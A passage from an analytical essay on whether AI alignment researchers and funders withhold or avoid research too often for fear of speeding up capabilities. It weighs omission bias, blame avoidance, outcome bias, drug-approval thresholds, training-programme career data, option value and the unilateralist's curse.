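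The expectation that researchers share their findings can still change how people judge withholding. Some of the students who thought the accident witness's silence was as bad as lying said she had a duty to tell the truth. Colleagues who believe that researchers have a duty to share useful findings may likewise judge the decision to withhold a paper more severely, but they usually don't know that a paper has been withheld.

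Omission bias also applies differently to not starting a project, not posting a result and refusing a grant. Not starting is the clearest omission, since nobody expects a researcher to pursue every idea she has. But she normally does another project instead, so she is choosing between two actions. Omission bias can't explain that choice unless she thinks of it as choosing whether or not to do the risky project. If she avoids a topic because another seems safer, she may be weighing the harms correctly, or she may be giving too little thought to what the first topic would have achieved.

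Whether withholding a finished result counts as an omission depends on the publication procedure. An author who never gets around to submitting a paper withholds it by omission. If an organisation releases papers automatically after a review period, somebody has to step in to stop one, so omission bias would favour publication. Under MIRI's 2018 policy, secrecy was the default, so the bias would favour withholding.

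A funder who refuses a grant makes a decision and sends a letter, so the refusal is an act in the ordinary sense. But it leaves the applicant roughly where she would have been if the funder had never existed, and many students accepted a similar excuse for the soldier. Funders also have a recognised responsibility to support good work, which may weaken the bias. A refusal is therefore less clearly an omission than a failure to start a project.

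### How much difference the bias could make

The vaccination experiments give a rough idea of how strong the bias might be. In one, students said on average that they would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000, compared with 10 for the disease. This is like counting a death from the vaccine as 1.8 deaths from the disease. A researcher who weighed spillovers in the same way would withhold any work whose harm exceeded about 55% of its good. Her only mistakes would be withholding work whose harm was between 55% and 100% of its good.

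Christiano estimates that the harm from an average safety project is 1% to 10% of its good. If he is right, a bias of this size would change the decision only for unusual projects with far more spillover than average. If spillovers instead cancel most of the average project's good, the bias would change the decision for many projects.

Some students would accept no deaths from the vaccine at all, which the average does not show. A researcher who treated spillovers that way would withhold nearly everything, however much good it might do. On Christiano's figures, such researchers could cause most of the loss from omission bias, even if they were a small part of the field.

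### A test that changes only the default

None of the experiments described here tested AI researchers. A similar experiment could give them a decision with fixed consequences and change only what happens if they do nothing. Suppose a researcher reads about a finished interpretability result. Publishing it would bring alignment research forward by three weeks and dangerous AI systems forward by one day, and nobody else would find it for several years. In one version, the paper stays private unless she approves its release by Friday. In the other, the organisation posts it on Friday unless she objects.

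The experimenters would assign people to the versions at random. Someone who cared only about the consequences would make the same choice in both, but omission bias would lead to more withholding in the version where release requires approval. The experimenters could also make a third group choose between releasing and withholding, with no default. Comparing the three groups would show whether a default of secrecy increases withholding, a default of release reduces it, or both.

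People might take the default as advice and assume that an organisation with a default of secrecy has reason to think the paper is dangerous. To prevent this, the experimenters could state in the instructions that a coin toss had set the default. They could separate omission bias from status quo bias by asking about continued access to a research tool, which outsiders either already have or don't. If the researcher did nothing, access would stay the same in some cases and change in others, as with Frank's and Henry's shares.

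If half the participants published under one default and 65% under the other, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person about several papers would reduce that number.

A difference between the groups would show that the default influences researchers, but not which group made better decisions. To judge that, the experimenters could vary the stated benefit to find the point at which people switch from withholding to publishing. They would also need to ask how much harm people think a day's acceleration does compared with the good of a day's alignment progress. Someone who believes it does ten times as much harm should publish when the benefit exceeds ten days of progress. If she does so when no default applies, but demands thirty days when release requires her approval, the default has tripled the benefit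 she requires.

### Fear and uncertain effects

307th suggested three psychological reasons why people concerned about AI risk hold back too much. One is loss aversion, since the fear of making the risk worse is greater than the joy of reducing it. Another, which 307th calls "status quo bias", is that people feel responsible for a problem once they do something connected with it. This is closer to omission bias.

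307th also suggests that fear distorts people's estimates of probability. Almost any action affects AI risk indirectly and uncertainly. According to 307th, frightened people underestimate the chance of benefits and overestimate the chance of harms. They readily believe that a capabilities paper will increase the risk by shortening timelines. But they doubt that capabilities researchers who worry about AI make the risk more credible to others, though this effect is about as uncertain.

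307th offered this without data. Ritov and Baron's vaccination experiments provide some indirect evidence, because they tested how people react to missing information. In one version, they told students that only 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's fatal side effects, that no available test could identify these children, and that the disease's overall death rate was unchanged. They still asked students for the highest overall death rate they would accept from the vaccine. Knowing about the susceptible group should have made no difference, but the average rate students would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4.

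In an experiment with 30 students, 18 became less willing to vaccinate and 3 became more willing when they learned that some children were especially susceptible to the vaccine. When the susceptibility was to the disease, 8 became less willing and 10 more willing. Missing information about the results of acting discouraged students from acting, but missing information about the results of doing nothing didn't consistently encourage them to act.

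The students did not seem to assume the worst. If they had imagined their own child in the susceptible group, a higher death rate within that group should have made them more reluctant, but Ritov and Baron found no such pattern. A researcher might similarly hold back because she can't tell who will use her paper, without overestimating the chance of misuse.

This doesn't refute 307th, because the students knew the overall risks and alignment researchers do not. Fear can distort a probability much more when nobody knows the correct one. Researchers could test this by recording, before they publish, how likely they think each paper is to contribute to later capabilities work and to later alignment work, then comparing these forecasts with what happened. If 307th is right, they should overestimate the contributions to capabilities and underestimate those to alignment. The opposite error is also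 plausible, since an author who wants to publish has reasons to think well of her paper.

### Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

If doing harm is worse than allowing it, as some people think, then giving more weight to harm from publishing isn't a mistake. Byrnes, replying to 307th, mentioned "first, do no harm" as another reason people avoid shortening timelines, without endorsing or rejecting it. Philosophers including Frances Kamm and Bonnie Steinbock have defended a moral difference between acts and omissions. Spranca and colleagues answer that such defences ultimately depend on intuitions about particular cases, and that the bias may have produced those intuitions. Their answer is incomplete, because the view that only consequences matter also depends partly on intuition.

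Ritov and Baron give a better argument in their vaccination paper. Suppose someone must either kill five people or let ten die, and the victims will be chosen at random from the same population either way. Each member of that population is twice as likely to die if ten are left to die, so everyone the rule against killing is meant to protect would prefer the act that kills five.

An AI catastrophe could kill almost anyone, whether it happened because a paper sped up capabilities or because a useful method was missing. If publishing alignment research lowers the overall risk, it lowers the risk for nearly everybody. This differs from sacrificing one identified person to save several others, where the victim has every reason to object. The difference is smaller if faster capabilities progress also harms particular groups, such as people whose jobs disappear sooner.

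Christiano has remarked that the good arguments for rules against doing harm mostly do not apply to spillovers. This seems right for several of the usual arguments. Harmful acts often reveal worse intentions than harmful omissions, but a researcher who publishes alignment work and one who withholds it may both be trying to reduce the risk. People who act often know more about the harm than people who don't, but here both researchers are guessing. Spranca and colleagues also mention that people learn to look after themselves when they know others may not help them, but other researchers can't easily make up for a result they don't know exists.

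Consent is a more serious consideration. A patient can agree to the risks of an operation, but the public hasn't agreed to faster AI progress, though it hasn't agreed to go without safety methods either. A researcher might say that the developers of unsafe systems are responsible for the danger they create, while she is responsible for anything she adds to it. This gives her some reason to be careful, but the harm from her paper also depends on what developers choose to do with it, so she would cause it less directly than if she built a dangerous system herself.

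Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, the decision to publish depends on how much worse. Someone who counted harm from publishing five times as heavily would raise Christiano's estimate from 1%–10% to 5%–50%, and would still publish the average project. An absolute ban on adding to the risk would forbid publishing it, but would also forbid a great deal else; one commenter on 307th's post joked that people worried about AI would have to leave the global economy and live as hermits.

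A rule against doing harm can still protect people from their own poor judgement. An author who would gain from publishing may underestimate the spillover, and a firm rule would leave her less room to talk herself into publishing. This argument applies to alignment research, but its strength depends on whether authors are more tempted to publish harmful work or to withhold useful work.

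## Blame avoidance among researchers and funders

Blame avoidance means choosing the option least likely to draw blame, even when another option has better expected results. A researcher with no omission bias of her own may still withhold a useful paper because she expects colleagues to blame her if it does harm.

The idea of blame avoidance comes from political science. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias". Voters react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains, so politicians who want to stay in office have good reason to put avoiding blame first. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) likewise explain blame avoidance by the losses that blame can bring to people pursuing a public career. An alignment researcher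 who is blamed might lose her colleagues' respect, a job or her next grant.

Weaver's list of strategies that politicians use to avoid blame includes keeping awkward issues off the agenda and passing the buck. A researcher can do much the same by staying away from a topic or sending her paper to a committee or a senior colleague. Weaver also found that politicians give up discretion even when using it would let them claim credit. An organisation with a blanket rule about secrecy does something similar, because no member then has to answer for a particular decision. Each of these can also be a sensible precaution, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone is avoiding blame.

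Blame avoidance concerns what a researcher expects others to think, unlike omission bias, which concerns what she herself thinks is wrong. If nobody could ever learn who had made the decision, she would have no blame to avoid, but omission bias would still make her reluctant to publish. An experimenter could therefore tell half the participants that colleagues will see their choices and promise the other half anonymity. If the first group withheld more, fear of blame would be the likely reason.

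Blame avoidance can be rational for a researcher even when it is bad for the field. Suppose a researcher has ten papers. She expects nine to do one unit of good each and the tenth to do three units of harm through spillover, but she can't tell which one is harmful. Publishing all ten would do six units of good overall. If colleagues give her one unit of credit for each useful paper and twenty units of criticism for the harmful one, she loses eleven units of reputation by publishing them all and none by withholding them. Her expectations about the papers and her colleagues are correct, so better estimates of the overall spillover risk wouldn't change her decision.

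People can also be blamed for withholding research. A company researcher who kept quiet about a method that would have prevented an accident would probably face severe criticism, but only if someone discovered that she had the method.

### Judging a decision by its result

The example depends on colleagues judging the decision to publish by its outcome. People often do this even when they know it is unfair. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision, made with the same information, as better when it turns out well.

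Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students stories about medical decisions. In one, a man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of stories, they rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of comparisons and higher after a failure in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their own ratings still showed the bias.

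In a much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) used only the heart operation and showed each person a single version of it. They analysed the answers of 692 people recruited online, who rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. People therefore judged the physician more harshly than the patient when the operation failed, but judged the two about equally when it succeeded. A researcher who publishes a risky result resembles the physician, because she takes the risk on behalf of other people. However, one medical story is a narrow basis for predicting how scientists judge one another, and the effect could be much smaller among them.

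Neither experiment included people who rated the operation without learning how it went. That matters here because a withheld paper has no known result. If a success raises an author's standing as much as a failure lowers it, publishing will on average help her reputation when most papers turn out well. It will on average hurt her reputation only if blame for failures outweighs credit for successes. Weaver's negativity bias suggests that it does. However, Aiyer and colleagues found that people held the decision-maker slightly more responsible for a success than for a failure (6.0 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

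Baron and Hershey also tested how people react to results that a decision-maker missed. In one story, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he learns how the gamble came out whichever he chooses. People rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Over all the gambles in the experiment, missed results moved the ratings by about 5 points and actual results by about 10. So people do hold a missed gain against someone when they can see it, though it counts about half as much as an actual result. Baron and Hershey note that they couldn't have done this with medical decisions, because the result of the treatment not chosen is usually unknown. When a paper is withheld, the result of publishing it is usually unknown too.

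Judging an author by results can be reasonable when colleagues don't know what she knew, because a bad result is some evidence that she overlooked a warning sign. Baron and Hershey ruled out this inference by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew. Readers of a published paper rarely know what its author expected, so some of the blame she receives may rest on a fair inference about her judgement.

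### Drug approval

The best-studied parallel is the approval of new medicines. A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market advocacy group, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reason to fear the first error much more. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, newspapers can write about some of the people who died. When it fails to approve a good one, people also die, but nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved. The commentary calls these deaths the "invisible graveyard".

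The argument explains why a regulator might be too cautious, but not how much caution would be right. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate the right amount for different diseases. By convention, a drug with no effect must have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, and trials are usually large enough to give an effective drug about an 80% chance. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead looked for the passing threshold and trial size that would do the least expected harm to patients.

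In simplified form, the expected harm is

*pαK* + (1 − *p*)*βL*,

plus any harm to patients during the trial. Here *p* is the probability that the drug doesn't work, *α* is the chance of approving it anyway, and *K* is the harm done if that happens. *β* is the chance of rejecting a drug that works, and *L* is the harm from losing it. For a trial of a given size, a looser threshold raises *α* and lowers *β*. Montazerhodjat and Lo based *K* and *L* on national statistics about the severity of each disease.

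Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published revised figures under the same title. The table gives the 2019 results for two cancers and the 2015 results for two other conditions.

| Disease | Threshold that minimises expected harm | Standard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9%–27.8% | 2.5% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 2.5% |
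| Prostate cancer | 1.2%–1.5% | 2.5% |

Someone with advanced pancreatic cancer risks little by taking a drug that doesn't work but could lose a great deal if an effective one never becomes available. The best approval threshold for that disease is about ten times as loose as the standard one, while the standard is too loose for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that it is meaningless to call a regulator too cautious without specifying the disease and what is at stake for its patients.

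One can also work backwards from an existing threshold to the weights that would justify it. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work, and a trial has the usual 80% chance of passing one that does. For a trial of that size, 2.5% is the best threshold only if approving a useless drug does about five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A 25% threshold would be best if rejecting a good drug did nearly eight times as much harm as approving a useless one.

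Strict drug approval has a serious defence that doesn't depend on protecting officials. Most candidate drugs may not work. If only 100 of 1,000 do, the usual standard approves about 80 of them along with 23 that don't. A significance threshold of 25% in trials of the same size would approve 98 effective drugs and 225 useless ones, so about 70% of approved drugs would be useless. Doctors would struggle to tell which to prescribe, and a useless drug can keep a patient from taking one that works. Companies would also have less reason to run careful trials. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that drugs with severe side effects have reached patients even under the current standard, which makes regulators understandably reluctant to loosen it.

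Their results also fit the blame explanation less well than they first appear to, because an agency that feared only the blame for bad approvals should not be too lenient about prostate cancer drugs. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, medicine took its conventional thresholds from other industries, especially manufacturing. A single threshold applied to every disease would be too strict for some and too loose for others, whether or not anyone feared blame. Fear of blame may still help to explain why the threshold has lasted. The FDA has since stopped requiring this fixed limit on false approvals when a trial formally builds in earlier evidence.

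Regulators can earn credit for caution too. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Thousands of children in other countries were born with malformed limbs because their mothers had taken it, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award. The public could see she had been right because other governments had allowed the drug.

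### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug regulator has trial results before it decides, but nobody can give an alignment paper to a few hundred AI developers, withhold it from a few hundred others and see whether the first group builds dangerous systems sooner. Montazerhodjat and Lo could also use official counts of death and disability for each disease. There is no such count of the people a paper's publication would help or harm. Christiano had to guess his inputs, which play the same role as *K* and *L*.

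A harmful drug has victims whose families can come forward, but if RLHF brought dangerous AI systems closer by a week, no particular person has yet suffered from it. Even when critics know who published the research behind a spillover, they can't point to a victim, so blaming a researcher requires an argument about what would have happened without her. This probably makes the blame weaker. Christiano is the researcher people most often associate with a capabilities spillover, yet the US government appointed him in 2024 to lead safety work at its AI Safety Institute. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Miotti and co-authors criticised his arguments but called it "extremely laudable" that he had made them in public. He was already eminent, and a less established researcher might have suffered more.

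When a drug is rejected, the company that developed it still wants it approved, and patients' groups may campaign for it. They can point to other countries where doctors already prescribe it. A withheld paper has nobody to campaign for it except its author, who chose to withhold it. Outsiders come closest to having a comparison when another group publishes the same idea. They can then see some of what happens, but they will usually not know that anyone had the idea earlier.

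If an organisation publishes only papers it considers at least 95% likely to be harmless, its threshold implies that publishing a harmful paper is 19 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. Its members may believe that ratio, and it may be correct, but they might also be surprised to see it written down.

### Pressures on researchers

Blame is only one influence on a researcher with an unpublished idea. She also has some incentives to keep it private and others to pursue it.

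Millidge thinks secrecy can raise a person's status. Anyone who claims to have a dangerous idea implies that the idea is powerful and that they are responsible enough to guard it. Nobody can check either claim without hearing the idea. He compares this to a market where nobody can bet against an asset, so its price stays too high. People will therefore claim to have dangerous ideas too often, and some may do so without having much of an idea at all.

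Millidge saw access to secret projects become a sign of rank inside organisations, because people who had it seemed more trusted. Leaders could also defend a decision by citing reasons too dangerous to share, which made it hard to question. Millidge assumes that most people do this in good faith, but warns that a cynical leader could use secrecy to isolate staff or to threaten someone who reports misconduct.

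All of this comes from one person's observations, and it applies only to people who let others know they are withholding something. A researcher who quietly leaves a draft in a folder avoids blame but gains no status. The status motive should therefore produce plenty of talk about secret ideas, while blame avoidance could produce withholding that nobody hears about.

Miotti and co-authors emphasise the pressures in the other direction. They say that venture capital, papers, prestige, excitement about new models and the satisfaction of beating benchmarks reward capabilities work far more than alignment work, so people will find arguments for advancing capabilities more quickly and easily than arguments against. They conclude that the arguments for advancing capabilities deserve much stricter scrutiny.

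Shah replied that this didn't match his experience at DeepMind or at CHAI, an alignment research centre in Berkeley. He suggested that many alignment researchers would recognise a different list:

- discomfort at the thought of contributing to a problem that could end humanity;
- social pressure and status, within the effective altruist and rationalist communities, for working on safety and not on capabilities;
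- a preference for philosophical or mathematical puzzles over machine-learning engineering;
- a wish to do something important.

The social pressure and the wish to do something important affected Shah most. The discomfort had affected him more in the past. Only the social pressure and the discomfort push directly towards caution about spillovers. A taste for puzzles may keep someone away from practical research without any thought of its dangers, and Shah notes that a wish to do something important could draw people towards practical research or away from it.

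Another commenter sided with Miotti and co-authors, saying that capabilities work was much easier to fund and more prestigious in the mainstream. The commenter also strongly wanted to believe that AI was less dangerous than it seemed. Shah replied that people should find out what others' incentives are before telling them how to correct for them. That is good advice, but he was also guessing about other researchers' incentives.

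The two sides also disagreed about which arguments influence alignment researchers. Shah said that hardly any effort had gone into persuading them to advance capabilities. He could think of only a few paragraphs by Christiano, one short comment of his own and one short post by someone else, while the arguments for slowing down were much more developed. Miotti and co-authors answered that alignment researchers are part of the wider world, often work at AI companies and care about status there. Shah accepted that peers influence people strongly, but he thought arguments from within the community mattered far more to alignment researchers. As evidence, he pointed out that these researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% while most of the world dismissed the idea.

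That seems right for people whose friends and colleagues mostly come from the alignment community. It is less convincing for someone who joined a large AI company and now spends most of the week with capabilities researchers. The pressures probably differ by group, roughly as follows.

| Group | Towards withholding or avoiding a topic | Towards pursuing or publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Academics and doctoral students | Little, unless they belong to the alignment community | Degrees, jobs and promotion depend on papers |
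| Researchers at AI companies | The employer may want to keep a valuable method from rivals | The employer wants better products, and colleagues admire people who provide them |
| Staff of small alignment organisations | Disapproval of work that advances capabilities; secrecy rules; status from guarding ideas | Donors and future employers want to see results |
| Newcomers and independent researchers | Fear of doing harm or looking careless | They need public work to get a job or a grant |

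At a company, commercial demand can encourage a research project and discourage its publication. Suppose a researcher finds a method that makes a model more honest and more useful. Her employer may put it into a product at once and keep the details private. The company then gets the gain in capabilities, while alignment researchers elsewhere can't use the method. This secrecy still keeps the gain from other developers, but it has little to do with caution about spillovers.

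Academics probably face the least pressure to withhold, and there are many of them. Most safety papers in the conference count for 2026 had no link to a listed safety organisation or funder, and presumably came from people with ordinary academic or commercial reasons to publish. If the field withholds too much, a minority of its researchers is therefore probably responsible. That minority could still produce a large share of the most valuable work, as 307th's argument implies.

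### What people can blame a funder for

A funder who supports a harmful project leaves a public record with a name, a date and an amount. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. Critics can still cite that grant when they argue that people worried about AI helped to speed it up. The grant went to a company that was openly building more capable systems, so it is little guide to spillovers from alignment research, but it shows how long a funder may be blamed for a grant.

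Funders publish almost nothing about the applications they refuse. Coefficient Giving publishes the grants it makes, as do the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. None of the three publishes a list of the applicants it turns down, which is reasonable because a public rejection could embarrass the applicant. None appears to publish a count of applications declined because of feared spillover either. Outsiders therefore can't count the refusals or separate those based on spillover from those based on a weak proposal or a shortage of money.

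When a funder rejects a proposal because the work is risky, even the applicant may not know why. If the letter gives no reasons, someone who proposed valuable but risky work receives the same letter as someone who proposed a bad idea. She may wrongly conclude that the work was poor and drop it. Explaining the concern would give her a chance to answer it or change the project, but it would also give her something to dispute, so a funder who wants to avoid blame has a reason to give no explanation.

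Funders face criticism for rejecting proposals in general, even if nobody can identify a particular mistake. Donors may complain if a fund leaves money unspent, and applicants talk to one another about who gets support. These complaints pressure funders to give away more money overall, but they do much less to protect any single risky project, because a funder can respond by giving the money to somebody else.

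That also limits the loss from a refusal. Suppose a project would do ten units of good and one unit of harm through spillover. If the funder refuses it and spends the money on a project that does eight units of good and no harm, the field loses one unit. If the money is never spent, the field loses nine. How much the field loses when funders are too cautious therefore depends heavily on whether they have other good projects to support.

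Some incentives may push funders the other way. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has provided most of Coefficient Giving's money. People who hold shares in an AI company could find it easier to believe that advancing capabilities is acceptable. This doesn't show that either man's investments affected any grant, and capabilities gains from published research would also help Anthropic's competitors. A more ordinary incentive is that grant-makers want impressive results to point to, and research that makes a model noticeably better is easier to show a donor than research that rules out a theory.

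### Training people for both kinds of work

Funders also pay for programmes that train new alignment researchers, and some graduates end up working on capabilities. This resembles the spillover from papers, but it is easier to measure because a programme can ask its former participants what they do.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, has counted how many of its alumni went into safety and how many went into capabilities. In one analysis, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or related safety work, another 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, that is about three people in capabilities for every hundred in safety. Someone from MATS later cited data that followed careers over time and gave a much less favourable ratio, one in capabilities for every eight in safety. Nobody can yet make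 a comparable count for papers.

A defence of MATS used an invented example to argue that the balance is favourable. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This ratio doesn't settle whether the programme does good, because one capabilities researcher may do more or less harm than one safety researcher does good.

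However, improving the ratio of safety to capabilities research isn't enough to make the programme beneficial. The 500 newcomers increase safety research by 50% and capabilities research by 5%. Christiano guessed that accelerating capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. If so, the two effects cancel, and spillovers from the new safety researchers' own work would make the programme slightly harmful overall.

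The real figures look much better than the invented ones. Using Christiano's inputs, a year of capabilities work does 0.1 to 1 times as much harm as a year of safety work does good. With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, the capabilities work cancels about 1% to 13% of the good, and spillovers from the safety work cancel another 1% to 10%. The person from MATS was more optimistic and thought one new safety researcher might balance a hundred new capabilities researchers, though one to ten "isn't crazy". One to ten matches the low end of Christiano's range for harm, and one to a hundred is ten times more favourable.

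These sums count everything alumni do as an effect of the programme. Many of those in safety might have gone there anyway, and some of those in capabilities were probably heading for an AI company before they applied. In a pessimistic case, the programme caused every move into capabilities but only a quarter of the moves into safety. The ratio would then be two to one, and the harm, including spillovers, would be between 6% and 60% of the good. MATS could get a better estimate by comparing the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected with those of applicants it narrowly accepted. Most funders couldn't do the same for research papers, but they could at least ask rejected applicants two years later whether the work went ahead.

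A commenter raised a larger objection, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest talented people in the risks of AI, and that those efforts may have done far more harm than good if the companies count as a result. Others replied that anyone who counts costs so broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a community that had thought about the problem for years before most people noticed it. One of them added that AI now attracts so much money and talent for other reasons that a training programme today could hardly speed up AI development as much.

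Both replies are reasonable, but neither quantifies the harm or the benefit. The alumni figures can't settle the matter either, because the founder of a new AI company is counted as one person working on capabilities, the same as a junior engineer.

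## Arguments for withholding despite the unseen cost

A researcher who fears blame for publishing may still be right to withhold her paper. Most people who argue for caution accept that secrecy slows alignment research, but they think publishing is more dangerous, or that an author who can't tell which is worse should not publish.

### A paper cannot be recalled

A researcher who withholds a result can still publish it later, but she can't undo publication once people have read it. Economists have studied similar choices, usually about irreversible projects such as building on wild land. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Because of this value, waiting can be the better choice even when going ahead would do more good than harm on average.

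An invented example shows how. A paper would do 10 units of good for alignment, but there is a 5% chance that it would also do 100 units of harm through spillover. Within a year, its author will find out which case she is in. Publishing now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5. If she waits, she will publish only if the paper turns out to be harmless, which has a 95% chance. The delay reduces the good by *d* units, so waiting is worth

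0.95 × (10 − *d*).

This is more than 5 when *d* is below about 4.7, so she should wait unless a year's delay would destroy nearly half the paper's value.

The result depends on her learning the answer. If she learns nothing during the year, she faces the same gamble with a less valuable paper. Publishing is then worth 5 − *d*, and she would have done better to publish at once. The OECD therefore treats a chance to learn as a third requirement, besides uncertainty and irreversibility. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) showed that for an all-or-nothing choice this option value can't exceed the value of the information.

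Most authors would be somewhere between certainty and ignorance. The table assumes that a danger, if there is one, may be found during the year, and that the author publishes if none is found.

| Chance that a year exposes the danger, if it exists | Waiting is better if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.9 |
| 0% | Never better |

An author can learn something in private by training a model with and without her method, or by asking a colleague who knows the capabilities literature. But the harm depends mostly on what other people would do with the result, and she can find out little about that while nobody else has it. Before she delays, she should be able to say what she expects to learn and by when, because otherwise she can use the same reason to keep waiting every year.

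Delay can also be irreversible. If dangerous systems arrive before the paper is published, the author can't recover the years in which others could have used it.

### When any one group can publish

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people could take an action that affects everybody. Even if they all want the common good, the action will happen too often when each relies on her own judgement, because it takes only one person who overrates it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

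If five groups have each found the same harmful result, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or 33%. The result is therefore published 67% of the time, even if no group is selfish, careless or biased. With *N* groups that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 99% for twenty groups when *p* is 20%.

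People who know they are in this position can correct for it by requiring a higher estimated benefit before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much higher in a simple model where good and bad initiatives are equally common and a typical error in judging one is 1 unit. If only one person could act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. The thresholds would be lower for alignment papers if most of them do more good than harm.

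One of their historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

In many fields, institutions already limit the damage from one person's mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects and should pass it on, because later stages of development exist to catch such problems. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI in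 all three groups. This supports caution about spillovers, because nobody at a later stage checks whether a paper will shorten timelines.

But the calculation exaggerates the danger if the groups' errors are related. Alignment researchers read the same forums and often talk to one another, so they may misjudge a result in the same way. If all five groups always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would stay at 20%. Withholding a result also achieves less when many other groups have it. In the example, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other four would publish anyway.

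A broader objection is that unilateral action has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had followed their principle of conformity and acted alone less often. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to the other people with access. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment and withheld funding already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule would only slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the historical examples by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Commenters on the post added that new technologies increasingly have irreversible global effects.

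In alignment research, the strength of the objection depends on where someone works. Members of small alignment organisations already face disapproval for publishing something risky, and a principle of conformity would add to it. But the principle might correct an academic's bias towards publishing.

### When any one person can veto

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block a good result. If publication needs the approval of five people, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting, the result will be blocked 67% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases in the unilateralist's curse, "with merely the sign reversed", and mention the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council. Armstrong concludes that people who could each block a project should raise their estimates of its benefits.

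Many unpublished papers fit this version better. If only one team has a result, no outsider can release it by mistake, but a co-author, manager or security reviewer may each be able to block its release. If a majority of the five decided instead, they would release a harmful result or block a good one only about 6% of the time, provided their errors were independent.

A norm proposed on an alignment forum would create vetoes of this kind. Under it, researchers would not share anything that the person who told them considers hazardous, even if they themselves think the danger is imaginary. The reasoning is that researchers disagree widely about AI risk and nobody knows who is right. If people passed on whatever they thought harmless, they would leak the secrets of whoever was right. Anyone who already knew the idea or later discovers it independently would be exempt.

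One reader took the norm to mean that any worried third party could stop a researcher from discussing a colleague's work, and called it a terrible policy. The norm's author replied that only the person who shared the idea has a say. Even so, a project that drew on private conversations with five colleagues would need all five to agree before publication. Going by the 67% figure, at least one of them would usually block a good paper.

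The norm also has an advantage that this calculation leaves out, which is that private criticism could increase because people may confide in more colleagues if they trust them to keep quiet. One commenter suggested that the obligation to keep quiet could expire once the listener would have found the idea alone, for example after a week.

### When others will find it anyway

In the comments on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, Byrnes advised waiting for someone else to publish any idea, X, that people building AGI are bound to discover. *Endgame safety for AGI* suggests using the wait to plan for each possible answer to the question that X would settle. Byrnes also sees a benefit if a company discovers X and keeps it secret, because the company could then go more slowly and spend longer on safety.

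Planning ahead works best when there are few possible answers. With three, researchers who divided their time equally among them would spend two thirds of it on plans they never used. With thirty, they would make little progress on any plan.

Elsewhere in the same post, Byrnes gives several reasons not to leave safety work until AGI is close, and they count against waiting for X:

- Researchers will be short of time, because a less careful developer may deploy first.
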